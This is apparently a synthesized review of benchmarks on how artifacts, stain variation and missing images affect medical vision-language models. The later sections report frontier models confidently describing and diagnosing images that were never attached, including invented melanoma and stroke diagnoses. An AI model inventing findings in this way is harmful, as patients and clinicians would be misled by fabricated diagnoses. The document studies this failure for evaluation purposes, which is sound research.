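The prompt sometimes affected answers more than the artifacts did. On chest X-rays with weak motion artifacts, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 80.9% when Cheng and colleagues asked for a one-word category and 33.1% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, which led it to refuse more often. With step-by-step prompts, MedGemma's conclusion contradicted its own reasoning on 20.4% of clean X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion artifacts, a problem that can't be detected by scoring only the final answer.

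### Forty kinds of damage in MedFM-Robust

MedFM-Robust, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues that defines severity by structural similarity, is broader. It has 12 general types of damage, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation, and 28 medical ones, including metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI, scatter in X-rays and stain changes in pathology. The benchmark covers eight imaging types, and each image gets only the damage that suits its type. Cui and colleagues tested five VLMs on answering questions, writing captions and locating objects.

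The questions come from OmniMedVQA, a multiple-choice set that typically offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points, which left it at 30.9%. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma lost 3.1 points, the least of any model.

Caption scores hardly changed, falling by less than 0.02 on BLEU, which measures word overlap, even at high severity. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on general features that the artifacts leave intact. But a model could also keep its score by repeating stock phrases from radiology captions, much as DriveLM-Agent did with driving answers, and Cui and colleagues don't report testing the models without images.

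They also conclude that medical damage is disproportionately harmful, because nine of the 15 most damaging types for segmentation networks, which outline organs and lesions, were medical. This is weak evidence, since nine out of 15 is 60%, while medical types make up 70% of the benchmark (28 of 40). The segmentation tests used only 19 types, and the paper does not give the number that were medical. When models answered questions about the images, ordinary motion blur and Gaussian blur did the most harm, while X-ray artifacts and changes to the range of gray levels displayed had a moderate effect.

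### Gemini's unexplained loss

Gemini's 36-point loss seems inconsistent with Cui and colleagues' report that the most damaging artifact types lowered question accuracy by around 8 points. Gemini lost 36.1 points, GPT-4o-mini about 6 and the three medical models at least 3.1 each, so the five models lost at least 10.3 points on average across all artifact types. The most damaging types must lower average accuracy by at least that much, so either the 8-point figure leaves out Gemini or the two results cover different conditions.

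Refusals or unreadable answers could account for the loss. If Gemini had refused 54% of the questions with damaged images, or answered them in a form that the scoring program could not read, and had kept its clean accuracy on the rest, it would have scored 30.9%. Cheng and colleagues saw refusals change with both the image and the prompt, so this is plausible. Cui and colleagues don't mention refusals or unreadable answers in the third version of the paper or on the project page, but Gemini's raw answers would show whether this happened. Until someone checks them, the 36.1-point loss is poor evidence that Gemini reads damaged scans badly.

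### Locating an object

The drop in object location scores is easier to believe because two related models show it. On damaged scans, MedGemma's score fell 43.1 points to 22.3%, and MedGemma 1.5's fell 40.2 points to 29.0%. The models must draw a box around a structure, and an answer counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box (intersection over union) is at least 0.5. This rule is strict enough that two boxes of equal size fail it if one is more than a third of a box width to the side, so a model could find the right organ in a noisy scan and still score zero.

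Compression and noise lowered accuracy the most, by about 33 points each. Neither moves anything in the image, so the drop isn't simply due to comparing the model's box with a reference box that is now in the wrong place.

Cui and colleagues blame the fine-tuning. They adapted the medical models to this task with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Segmentation networks tuned with LoRA also lost about twice as much overlap on damaged images as fully retrained ones. For the VLMs, however, the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the task. The untuned general-purpose models located at most 10% of objects on clean images, too few for their robustness to serve as a reference. Locating objects precisely may need more image detail than answering a multiple-choice question.

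Other evidence also weighs against a general conclusion about LoRA. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning methods on three medical question sets with four kinds of change in the data. No method was consistently the most robust, though LoRA performed best on data like the training set.

### Aliasing compared with milder artifacts

In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated six artifacts: motion, aliasing and banding (regular stripes from radio interference) in MRI; sparse views and low dose in CT; and patient movement in X-rays. The table shows accuracy on closed questions from SLAKE, a medical question set, and the change in points under each artifact. Lingshu is the only medical model here, and its training data included SLAKE.

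| Model | Clean MRI | Aliasing | Banding | Clean CT | Sparse views | Low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 91.8% | −35.2 | −3.3 | 78.6% | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.3% | −26.2 | −7.4 | 79.6% | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.0% | −23.0 | −1.6 | 73.5% | −13.6 | −7.6 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 77.0% | −17.2 | −2.5 | 78.6% | −10.7 | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | −15.6 | 0.0 | 70.7% | −5.0 | −2.9 |

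Aliasing harmed every model far more than any other artifact did. Xu and colleagues explain that it destroys the overall structure of the image, whereas the other artifacts affect detail and resolution. A test with only pixel noise would have missed this weakness. Movement in X-rays had much less effect. Lingshu's score did not change and InternVL's rose by 0.7 points, but Qwen's fell by 8.3.

Closed questions, which offer fixed answers, revealed less of the damage than open ones. Sparse views lowered Lingshu's score on closed questions by only 1.4 points, but on open questions its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, fell from 75.1 to 59.8. Fixed options may let a model pick the right answer even when it has only a vague impression of the scan. Some SLAKE questions also ask for basics such as the organ or the type of scan, which a stripe or a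 little grain rarely obscures, so the small losses don't show that a model's diagnoses would stay accurate.

### Are medical models steadier?

Cui and colleagues conclude that medical models are more stable than general-purpose ones, and that MedGemma is the most stable overall. But Cheng and colleagues found that MedGemma lost more accuracy than any other model they tested on flawed eye photographs, and that BiomedCLIP's performance dropped sharply on noisy X-rays. Xu and colleagues compared five models on sparse-view CT and rate GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, as the most robust.

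Low clean accuracy explains part of the disagreement. Among the models in the table, those with higher clean accuracy lost more under aliasing. Lingshu scored highest on clean images and lost the most, and GPT-4o-mini scored lowest and lost the least. If chance on closed questions is about 50%, Lingshu, GPT-5-mini and Qwen each lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing. Medical training made no visible difference to that share.

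With the same correction, MedGemma's small drop of 3.1 points does not establish that it is steadier than GPT-4o-mini. The general-purpose models outscored the medical ones on clean images in MedFM-Robust, which suggests that MedGemma started below GPT-4o-mini's 50.0%. Cui and colleagues don't state its starting score in the text. If it was 45%, MedGemma lost 16% of its advantage over chance. If it was 35%, it lost 31%, which is worse than GPT-4o-mini's 24%.

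But clean accuracy doesn't fully explain how much each model lost. Lingshu and InternVL both scored 78.6% on clean CT images, but with sparse views Lingshu lost 1.4 points and InternVL lost 10.7. Lingshu is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL, which lost 13.6 points, so the additional training probably helped, perhaps because it was medical or because it included SLAKE itself. If Gemini's loss reflects real errors, it would also remain an outlier after the correction, at 86% of its advantage over chance.

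"Medical models" may be too broad a category for this comparison. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of three medical question sets, found that the choice of image encoder alone changed the robustness drop by up to 25%. Two medical models with different encoders may therefore have less in common than a medical model and the general-purpose model it was built from.

### RobustMedCLIP and MediMeta-C

One proposed remedy is to tune the image encoder on a small number of clean medical images. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) did this with BiomedCLIP by training LoRA matrices in the encoder on 10% of the clean training images from each dataset. The resulting model, RobustMedCLIP, picks the closest description and writes no text, like BiomedCLIP.

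Imam and colleagues' test set, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five severity levels to five kinds of medical image, including mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal OCT. The corruptions are generic ones from photography: two kinds of pixel noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness changes, contrast changes and pixelation. X-ray machines don't produce zoom blur, for example, so the results are more about general image damage than radiology artifacts. The researchers also used MedMNIST-C, an older set with smaller images.

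| Test set | BiomedCLIP, clean → corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (MediMeta-C) | 37.5% → 38.0% | 60.9% → 50.8% |
| Mammography (MediMeta-C) | 46.9% → 48.6% | 60.7% → 60.6% |
| Retinal OCT (MediMeta-C) | 20.7% → 22.1% | 67.7% → 48.2% |
| Chest X-ray (MedMNIST-C) | 52.6% → 41.2% | 87.0% → 68.0% |

Tuning raised clean accuracy on nine of the ten datasets, as expected, since the model had trained on images from the same collections. On one set of eye photographs, it lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 12.8%. In most rows of the table, corrupted accuracy also rose, but by less than clean accuracy, so the gap between the two grew. On the first chest X-ray set, corruption lowered RobustMedCLIP's accuracy by 10 points, while BiomedCLIP's clean accuracy was already too low to fall. The tuned model is more useful on damaged images mainly because it has learned the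 task.

RobustMedCLIP's mammography row looks perfectly robust, almost certainly because the model gave the more common answer for nearly every image. Another model, UniMedCLIP, scored exactly 39.57% on clean mammograms and under every corruption, which means it always gave the same one of the two answers. Always giving the other answer would score 60.43%, and RobustMedCLIP's 60.74% is one image better, out of 326.

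Imam and colleagues measure robustness with the mean corruption error, which compares a model's error rate $E$ with that of CLIP, a general-purpose matching model, over all corruptions $c$ and severity levels $s$:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{CLIP}}}$$

Lower robustness results are better, and the formula doesn't use the model's score on clean images. A model can therefore improve its result by becoming more accurate in general or by repeating a common answer. On MedMNIST-C's breast images, UniMedCLIP scored 73.08% in every condition and got the best robustness result of all.

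Noise remained a serious problem after tuning. On the MedMNIST-C chest X-ray task, which has two possible answers, RobustMedCLIP scored 86.3% with zoom blur but 40.8% with Gaussian noise.

### Correcting the encoder's output

Xu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and correct the features that its image encoder computes. They apply the method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

1. They run 100 pairs of clean and damaged images through the encoder and record the features at every layer. Clustering these gives eight typical examples for each combination of scan type and artifact.
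2. For a new image, each layer finds the nearest typical example, and the layers vote on the scan type and artifact.
3. If the vote is "clean", the image passes through unchanged. Otherwise each layer's features $f^l$ move slightly in the direction that leads from damaged to clean examples:

$$\hat{f}^{\,l} = f^{\,l} + \alpha\, p^{\,l}$$

Here $p^l$ is the main direction of the differences between the paired images and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

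Accuracy on closed SLAKE questions rose under all six artifacts. With aliasing it rose from 54.1% to 60.3%, still far below the 77.0% on clean images. With X-ray movement it rose from 80.6% to 87.5%. These gains are based on few questions. The X-ray scores are all consistent with a set of 72 questions, in which case the 6.9-point gain would be five more correct answers. On the larger OmniMedVQA set, the gains were between 1.0 and 4.3 points.

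The method is meant to leave clean images unchanged, but it could lower accuracy on them, depending on how often the vote mistakes a clean image for a damaged one. Xu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy with the correction switched on. The typical examples also come from the same six simulated artifacts as the test. A real scan with an artifact outside that list, or with two at once, would still be assigned to the nearest match and might receive the wrong correction.

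### Building robustness into pre-training

Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026), in *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, intervene earlier, during pre-training. Their model learns by filling in hidden parts of paired medical images and texts. The training program also adds disturbances, rewards the model for representing data from different hospitals and scanners similarly, and sometimes withholds the image or the text entirely.

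Filvantorkaman and Piri's method raised accuracy on perturbed questions from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, from 69.1% to 75.6%. They also report 78.9% accuracy on data from a different source than the training data, 3.8 points above the best competing method. If that test used undamaged images and the same competitor, their method also raised accuracy without perturbations, and perturbations lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the competitor. Their abstract gives no accuracy for clean images from the training source, so the method's effect on those images is unclear.

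Withholding images during training could also produce part of this gain, because the model may learn to rely on the wording of the question, and its answers would then change less when the scan is damaged. Testing the model without images before and after the new training would show whether it has become better at reading poor scans or only relies on them less.

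## How do stain, focus and slide defects affect models that read pathology images?

Strong blur made one pathology model label nearly every lung tissue image as normal, although more than three quarters of the images showed tumor. Changes in stain usually do less damage, but they can lead a model to use the hospital a slide came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because the image encoders in pathology models pick up that information. Most of this evidence comes from encoders and from models that match images to labels, and few tests have covered models that write answers.

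### From tissue to tiles

A technician embeds the tissue in wax, shaves off a section a few micrometers thick and lays it on a glass slide. The section is nearly transparent, so the laboratory adds two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A thin cover glass goes on top, and a scanner photographs the slide through a microscope lens. Each step can introduce a defect:

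| Defect | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| Fold | The section creases on the glass, doubling its thickness |
| Stain too weak, too strong or off-color | Dye recipe, age of the dye, time in the dye |
| Bubble | Air trapped under the cover glass |
| Pen mark | A pathologist marks an area on the glass |
| Blur | The scanner focuses at the wrong depth |
| Color shift | The scanner's lamp, sensor and software |
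| Compression | The software discards detail to shrink the file |

The result is a *whole-slide image*. At 0.26 micrometers per pixel, a section 15 millimeters square is about 57,000 pixels wide and contains more than 3 billion pixels. If the image were shrunk to the 896 by 896 pixels that MedGemma takes, each pixel would cover about 17 micrometers, wider than most cell nuclei. Models therefore usually receive small tiles. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels at half a micrometer per pixel is 112 micrometers wide, so covering the section takes about 18,000 tiles.

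To diagnose a whole slide, a second network combines the tiles:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the encoder's output for tile $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight the network learns to assign. The network can give a folded or inky tile a low weight, but this doesn't help with a weak stain or a scanner's color shift because those affect every tile.

### One pixel under a weaker stain

The simplest way to imitate stain variation is to shift an image's hue, saturation and brightness, as Cui and colleagues do in MedFM-Robust. This changes every color in the same way, so it can't weaken one dye without changing the other.

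Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, separate the dyes first. Dye absorbs light exponentially, so a logarithm converts brightness $I$ into *optical density*, which adds up across dyes:

$$\text{OD} = -\ln\frac{I}{255} \approx i_H\, s_H + i_E\, s_E$$

The vectors $s_H$ and $s_E$ describe how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of dye in the pixel. (A third term, omitted here, collects whatever the two dyes don't explain.)

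Take a purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 130, 83 and 128, and typical vectors $s_H = (0.56, 0.72, 0.41)$ and $s_E = (0.22, 0.80, 0.56)$:

1. The optical densities are 0.67, 1.12 and 0.69.
2. Solving for the two dyes gives $i_H = 1.0$ and $i_E = 0.5$.
3. To imitate a laboratory that uses half as much hematoxylin, the program sets $i_H$ to 0.5 and leaves $i_E$ unchanged. The densities become 0.39, 0.76 and 0.485.
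4. Converting back gives 173, 119 and 157, a paler and pinker pixel.

The program changes the dyes' colors instead of their strength by keeping the amount of each dye and replacing its color vector. Changing the color or the strength doesn't move the nuclei or alter the correct diagnosis.

Halving the strength of a dye is well within the range found in real slides. In a collection of colorectal cancer slides from 738 patients, Schoenpflug and colleagues measured hematoxylin strengths from 0.57 to 3.10. They also compared slides of the same tissues made with several laboratory protocols and scanners. Hematoxylin strength depended more on the protocol, while the difference in color between the dyes depended more on the scanner. In their figures, eosin strength varied slightly more between protocols (0.28) than between scanners (0.25), although they write that it depended more on the scanner.

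### Blur, pen marks and stain in matching models

PathCLIP, like BiomedCLIP, compares an image with short descriptions and picks the closest. Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis*, applied seven corruptions at four levels each. On lung tiles, where the task was to tell tumor from normal tissue, clean accuracy was 92.1%:

| Corruption | Mildest level | Strongest level |
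|---|---|---|
| Blur | 52.4% | 21.8% |
| Reduced resolution | 71.5% | 22.4% |
| Pen marks | 50.3% | 43.5% |
| Hue shift, worse direction | 79.4% | 38.5% |
| Reduced saturation | 73.2% | 71.8% |

Of the 8,406 tiles, 1,832 (21.8%) were normal. Under the strongest blur, then, PathCLIP almost certainly classified every tile as normal and missed every tumor. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

Part of the drop may come from some other difference in how the program handled clean and altered images, rather than from the corruptions themselves. On the lung tiles, even a slight change in saturation lowered accuracy by 19 points or more. On a second set, of bone tumors, nearly every mild corruption lowered it from 69.7% to about 63%. When such different kinds of damage have the same effect, a difference in handling is the more likely cause. Blur still did far more harm than saturation on the lung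 tiles. On the bone tumors, the strongest blur lowered accuracy only to 59.5%, perhaps because those images were 1,024 pixels wide and shrinking them to the model's 224 pixels hides a blur of a few pixels. Zheng and colleagues call PathCLIP relatively robust, but the lung results don't support that.

*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tiles from the same colorectal slides with and without *stain normalization*, which adjusts every image to one reference stain. The study used the Macenko method, which separates the dyes much as in the example above and then recombines them with the reference colors and strengths. Without normalization, scores were 2% lower for BiomedCLIP and up to 12% lower for other matching models.

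The wording of the labels could matter more than the stain. CONCH, a pathology model trained on 1.17 million captioned images, had a balanced accuracy of 66.5% with one phrasing and 39.8% with another on the same images. Results from a study that tests stain with a single phrasing may therefore reflect the phrasing as much as the model.

### Models that write their answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, blurred the images in PathMMU, a set of multiple-choice pathology questions, and report that several models' accuracy stayed fairly stable even under strong blur. They take this as a sign that the models make little use of fine detail. Their other tests on the same questions, where guessing scores about 23%, show how little some of the models had to lose:

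| Model | Correct image | No image | Blank image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.0% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 34.6% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% | 34.2% |

The first three models have pathology training, and Qwen2.5-VL is general-purpose. PathGen-LLaVA scored higher with an unrelated pathology image than with none, so part of its 11-point visual gain comes from having any pathology image. The correct image raised its score by only about 6 points more than an unrelated one did. If blur erased all the content of the correct image, the score might therefore fall by at most about 6 points, and the model would look robust. The same blur could lower Qwen2.5-VL's score by about 17 points.

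Zhang and colleagues also built a test, PathBind, by removing questions that several language models could answer from the text alone. Giving PathGen-LLaVA the images raised its accuracy by 16.9 points on PathBind, compared with 9.8 points on the original benchmarks. They ran the blur test only on PathMMU, although blurring the PathBind images would be more informative, and they did not vary the stain. Their 18 models include GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro but not PathChat, a well-known pathology assistant.

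General medical models may not read clean tiles well enough for a stain test to be informative. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma and Gemma 3 on sorting colorectal tiles into nine tissue types. MedGemma got 40.6% right and Gemma 3 got 35.5%. The paper also compared two collections of slides from different patients, but their publishers had already normalized the stain in both, so the comparison covers only the differences that remained.

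### Does the encoder record the hospital or the disease?

Tests of encoders are relevant to VLMs because the language model receives only what the encoder passes on. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran 2,000 tiles through ten pathology encoders. The tiles covered five cancer types from five medical centers. For each tile $i$, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar encoder output and counted how many shared its cancer type $y$ and how many shared its center $c$:

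$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbf{1}[c_j = c_i]}$$

A score below 1 means that similar tiles share a center more often than a cancer type. Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1, including UNI2-h at 0.93 and Phikon-v2 at 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored higher, at 1.2. With de Jong and colleagues' mix of cancers and centers, an encoder that grouped tiles perfectly by cancer and ignored the center would score about 4, well above Virchow2's 1.2. It would not reach infinity, which they give as the ideal value, because some neighbors share a center by chance.

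A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's output correctly identified the center for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer type for 83.0%. The evidence that the center affects a diagnosis comes from the errors in a second test, in which De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by the types of its nearest neighbors. When this method misclassified a breast or colon tile using Phikon-v2, the closest tile of the wrong type came from the same center more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

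Encoders trained with text also differ in how strongly they group slides by hospital. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports that this grouping was strong for PLIP, an image-text matching model trained on images from Twitter, and much weaker for KEEP, another matching model.

### How a color becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a cancer center and a general hospital each supply 1,000 training slides. The cancer center's stain is bluish and 900 of its slides are malignant, while the general hospital's stain is pinker and 100 of its slides are malignant. A model that labels bluish slides malignant and pinker slides benign gets 90% right from color alone. If the general hospital then changes its dye and its slides turn bluish, the model labels all of them malignant and gets only 10% of that hospital's slides right.

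Blurring the slides wouldn't reveal that this model relies on color, because blur leaves the average color unchanged and accuracy would stay at 90%. Testing on slides from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal it either. The problem is worse if tiles from one slide appear in both the training and test data. Sinhal and colleagues report this overlap in the colorectal set they used, and they treat a small specialist network's 99.7% score on that set as inflated.

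Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, used the output of existing encoders to train classifiers for 14 soft-tissue tumors and similar conditions. They trained the classifiers on slides from one London hospital and tested them on slides stained in 74 institutions. The encoders included the multimodal models CONCH, TITAN and PRISM, but the study used only the image side of these models.

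| Encoder | Same hospital | 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| ResNet50 (no pathology pre-training) | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Stain may not account for all of the loss, because the outside slides came from other patients and a specialist hospital is likely to receive difficult cases. To isolate the effect of stain, Chai and colleagues also cut sections from one case of each tumor and had 30 laboratories stain them. The outputs of UNI-v2 and TITAN grouped by diagnosis rather than by laboratory, which Chai and colleagues interpret as robustness to stain. But all the sections for each diagnosis came from a single piece of tissue, so their outputs may have grouped together only because the sections were nearly identical.

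Tests with simulated stains suggest that stain alone usually has little effect on performance. Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 classifiers that detect a DNA-repair defect in colorectal cancer, using weak and strong stains and dyes of similar and distinct colors. They measured AUC, the probability that a slide with the defect gets a higher score than one without. The median change was at most 0.6 points under each stain, though the largest single loss was 7.8 points. These results may understate the harm. Each simulation gave every slide the same stain strength or the same dye colors, which removed differences between slides and may have helped the classifiers. AUC also depends only on how slides are ranked, so a stain that raised every score equally would not change it but would push more slides without the defect over a fixed threshold.

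Changing scanners affects some models more than others. In tests by Chai and colleagues, CONCH and Virchow lost accuracy when training and test images came from different scanners, while the accuracy of TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed high. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that a specialist network for outlining tumors had similar overlap scores on five scanners, from 82.9% to 84.6%.

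### Normalization and more varied training

Normalization helped the matching models in Al Majzoub and colleagues' test, but it can also make models perform worse. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, the Macenko method lowered the average AUC on an outside hospital's slides from 0.761 to 0.688 with the UNI encoder and from 0.753 to 0.701 with CTransPath. This may be because the normalized colors were less like those in the encoders' training images.

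Stain normalization also doesn't remove every sign of which hospital a slide came from. It matches the dyes but not sharpness, section thickness or compression, and an encoder can pick up any of these. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 encoders by Kömen and colleagues, who combined stain normalization with a statistical correction of the encoder's output and found that accuracy still fell between medical centers.

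Stain augmentation randomly varies the colors during training so that color stops predicting the diagnosis. It works best while the encoder is being trained. Most researchers now train only a small classifier on the output of a pretrained encoder, and Schoenpflug and colleagues note that augmentation has less influence at that stage.

Adding real slides from other laboratories to the training set can still help. When Chai and colleagues added 121 such slides to the original 835, accuracy on the 74-institution test rose significantly for CONCH and UNI-v2. The gains for TITAN, PRISM and Virchow, which had lost less accuracy before the addition, were not statistically significant. CONCH and UNI-v2 also became slightly less accurate on the original hospital's slides, perhaps because they had partly relied on its familiar stain.

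## Do models answer medical questions without using the image?

Some models answer medical questions without using the image, and many more are able to. Frontier models of late 2025 confidently described medical images that nobody had attached, and kept much of their test accuracy without any images. This is a fault in how they handle missing input, but it doesn't show that they ignore the images they do receive. When researchers swapped chest X-rays between patients, three of five multimodal models often changed their answers to match the new X-ray. Of the other two, one answered yes to every question, and the other changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed.

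### Questions about images that don't exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, defines a *mirage* as a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds a false detail to something it did receive.

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0 to measure how often mirages occur. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and tissue slides to birds and license plates. Each question assumes there is an image, for example by asking what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The model receives the question with no image, no other instructions and no hint that anything is missing. For questions that could also make sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned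 the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

The frontier models in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all had average rates above 60%. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke when asked about a brain scan and counted 98 people when asked about a photograph of a crowd, though it was given neither image.

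The judge's question covers missing images and uncertainty but, unlike the definition, not whether the response describes anything visual. A short, confident answer with no description would therefore also count as a mirage. This may inflate the rates somewhat, although the published examples are full of invented detail.

When Asadi and colleagues added to the prompt a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same companies' models did through programming interfaces, but this difference seemed to disappear when the prompt stated that there was an attachment.

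For five kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a description and a final diagnosis, again stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The question may cause part of this bias, since asking for a final diagnosis suggests there is something to diagnose. The bias is still dangerous, because a failed upload could lead to an urgent referral.

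### Invented diagnoses that depend on the patient

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, reused the Stanford prompt for chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and skin moles, including the false statement that one image was attached. Some requests gave no personal details, while others began with the user's age, race and sex (for example, a 65-year-old white man). The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis and the reasoning, but they could leave the diagnosis blank.

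The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses, according to the university's own account of the work, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Vohra's figures imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in almost half of its responses and accounted for about 90% of all the invented diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.7 invented one in about 4% of its responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did.

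Claude invented diagnoses mostly for a few patient profiles. It never diagnosed a mole when the request gave no personal details, but for a 65-year-old white man it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it named melanoma in none. The change affected GPT-5.4 less: for one group of older patients, it named a harmless age-related growth for 62% of requests about a "mole" and 65% of requests about a "lesion". GPT-5.4 also named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 responses about the chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man.

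Vohra points out that such patterns could come from bias in the training text or from real differences in prevalence, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Prevalence may explain the direction of the shift, but it can't justify a diagnosis of melanoma. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma, so a harmless mole is still the best guess for an older white man.

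Of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, 62 noted in the reasoning that there was no image but still filled in the diagnosis field. These responses don't meet the Stanford definition of a mirage because they mention the missing image. But hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would record a suspected melanoma.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results contrast with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which gave many diagnoses in the Stanford test. The newer model may be more careful, or the form may have helped because it included an explicit question about whether an image was present.

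### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six existing benchmarks with and without images. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM medicine in general. The other three, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, are not specifically medical. The *mirage score* is the share of a model's accuracy that remains without images:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

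The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

This ratio overstates how much the text reveals about the answers, because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in this test have yes-or-no answers, so a model that gets 75% of them right with images and guesses at random without them, getting about 50% right, would have a mirage score of 67%.

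Asadi and colleagues give detailed counts for three models and three benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy with images, then without:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

They write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM. Those counts would give it mirage scores of 47% and 49%, far below the reported averages. The counts may come from a separate run. In any case, the model with the highest accuracy with images on these benchmarks had the lowest accuracy without them.

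The strongest evidence that a benchmark doesn't test image use is a high score from a model that can't process images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test on chest X-rays. The training data didn't include the X-rays. On the test's private questions, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

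Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the questions were probably not in its original training data. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which wording. The comparison with radiologists is unfair because the model had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and they had not. The result shows that a model can get the highest score on this test without images, but not that the other models ignored the images they were given.

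### Guessing openly and answering as if an image existed

To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

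They suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image exists, using hidden patterns in the test that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, the usual check misses many questions that a model can answer without the image. But the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, and the comparison covered only one model, so other explanations remain possible.

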